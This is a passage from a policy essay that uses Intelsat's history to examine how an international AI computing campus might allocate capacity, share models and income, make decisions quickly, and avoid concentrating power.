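Intelsat let its members apply for satellite capacity, tried to meet their requests, and charged every user the same rate for the same type of service. After 1973 each member's investment share was based on its actual use, so a country that made more calls owned more of the system, paid more towards it and usually had more votes.

At an AI campus, that rule would let a member increase its votes by running pointless jobs, although it would have to pay for them. More seriously, the heaviest users, who would lose the most from strict safety limits, would have the most say over them. Use is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a training run is safe, though it is a sensible basis for charges.

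Computing time also has to follow the purpose of the campus. As an illustration, the members might divide Abilene's capacity like this:

- 50 per cent for the joint programme
- 30 per cent for members' own projects, in proportion to their shares
- 15 per cent for hospitals, universities and other applicants from any country, chosen on merit
- 5 per cent for emergencies and repairs

A member with 2 per cent of the shares would control about 6,100 H100-equivalents around the clock. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could do nearly four times GPT-4's training computation in a year. Thirteen such members could reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year by pooling their time. The training limit should therefore apply to combined jobs, and members should have to tell the operator before lending time to each other.

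Unused computing time should return to the common pool after a month or so. If members could sell it freely, poorer states would probably sell theirs to the same large companies that rented the campus before the conversion. That might be a good deal for those states, but the machines would be used much as they were before.

The rules also need a penalty for not paying. CERN withdraws a member's vote once its debts exceed two years of contributions. Under Intelsat's interim terms, a member lost its rights after three months without paying. The shorter period suits an AI campus better, because two years is 40 per cent of a chip's five-year life.

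### Sharing models and income

Contractors kept ownership of what they invented under Intelsat contracts, but Intelsat's members could use those inventions free of charge in the satellite system and on fair terms for other purposes. An AI developer would prefer this arrangement to Forethought's, in which the project owns the models. Intelsat's terms might be worth offering to a company whose researchers the joint body badly needed.

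Intelsat's openness, like Euratom's, would be a poor precedent for sharing model weights. Members could share safety methods and test results freely, use the models through a remote service, and require a major decision before anyone received the weights. States outside the project could also buy remote access, as under Forethought's plan.

On the earlier estimates, a new gigawatt campus might take in close to $24 billion a year at commercial prices and cost about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. If the surplus of about $15 billion were divided according to Forethought's shares, the United States would receive about $8 billion, the other eight founders $2.3 billion together, and states in good standing $1.5 billion. India would receive around $150 million and a very small country perhaps $4 million. Prices would fall as newer chips came out, and a campus that served hospitals at cost would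 earn no surplus.

Intelsat paid its operating costs first, then repaid members' capital, and only then paid them a return. A joint body should also set aside a reserve for new chips before it pays members any return.

### Would it be too slow?

Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main disadvantages of an international project. Slow decisions could let competitors overtake it, and incompetent ones could cause its managers to lose control of a dangerous system.

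Forethought argues that Intelsat moved quickly. Its members signed the interim terms two years after Congress created Comsat, launched their first satellite eight months later, and covered the whole world by 1969. They started with a small group and postponed the hardest arguments. But Intelsat was fast partly because the United States had 61 per cent of the votes and its company, Comsat, ran the system. The members negotiated the permanent terms on a more equal footing, and those took four years from the first conference to taking effect. An AI project whose members had real power over one another would probably move more slowly than early Intelsat.

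Daily work can still be quick if the members delegate it. Intelsat's board had to meet only four times a year. A gigawatt campus loses about $1.7 billion of its value in three months, so its manager would need authority to repair machines and schedule approved jobs between meetings. Comsat needed approval for contracts above $500,000 under Intelsat's interim terms, but a campus manager would need a much higher limit.

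Slow decisions do less harm under a facility cap than Forethought's critics might fear, because nobody else can lawfully build a site as large. Delay in starting a frontier training run may even be useful, since it gives safety researchers time to study the previous model, but delay in stopping one is dangerous. The voting rules should therefore set a high threshold for starting a frontier run and a low one for pausing it. Intelsat's sixty-day rule, which made approval easier after a deadlock, would suit decisions about cooling equipment but not about dangerous training.

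### Would it concentrate power?

A monopoly on the most capable AI would give its managers extraordinary power, even if they worked for nine governments. Forethought accepts that a centralised project carries more of this risk than well-regulated private companies, and that it might produce less innovation. Bostrom's plan for worldwide shareholding avoids a single project, though it gives foreign governments little control over particular training runs.

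Forethought replies that the likely alternative may be a project run by the United States alone. Each coalition partner has reason to fear domination by the others and will demand safeguards. A single leader with authoritarian ambitions would also need the other governments' cooperation. The plan's shut-off switches and split weights are meant to give those governments some practical means of refusing.

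This is a fair argument for a coalition whose partners can really say no, but it is much weaker for the draft treaty, which gives the United States control of every ordinary decision and possibly the major ones. One restriction the draft gives as an example is that the models should not be loyal to any single country or person. But a member with two-thirds of the votes could remove that restriction, and the other founders would have paid billions of dollars for a project they could not restrain.

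The danger also depends on what the campus does. A site that runs existing models for hospitals gives its managers influence over prices and waiting lists, while one that trains the world's only frontier model gives them influence over nearly everything. Members could start with public services and require a separate vote, subject to the founders' test, before the campus trains frontier models. They should make that rule harder to amend than the rest of the treaty, because pressure to change it will be greatest when the campus is close to producing something valuable.
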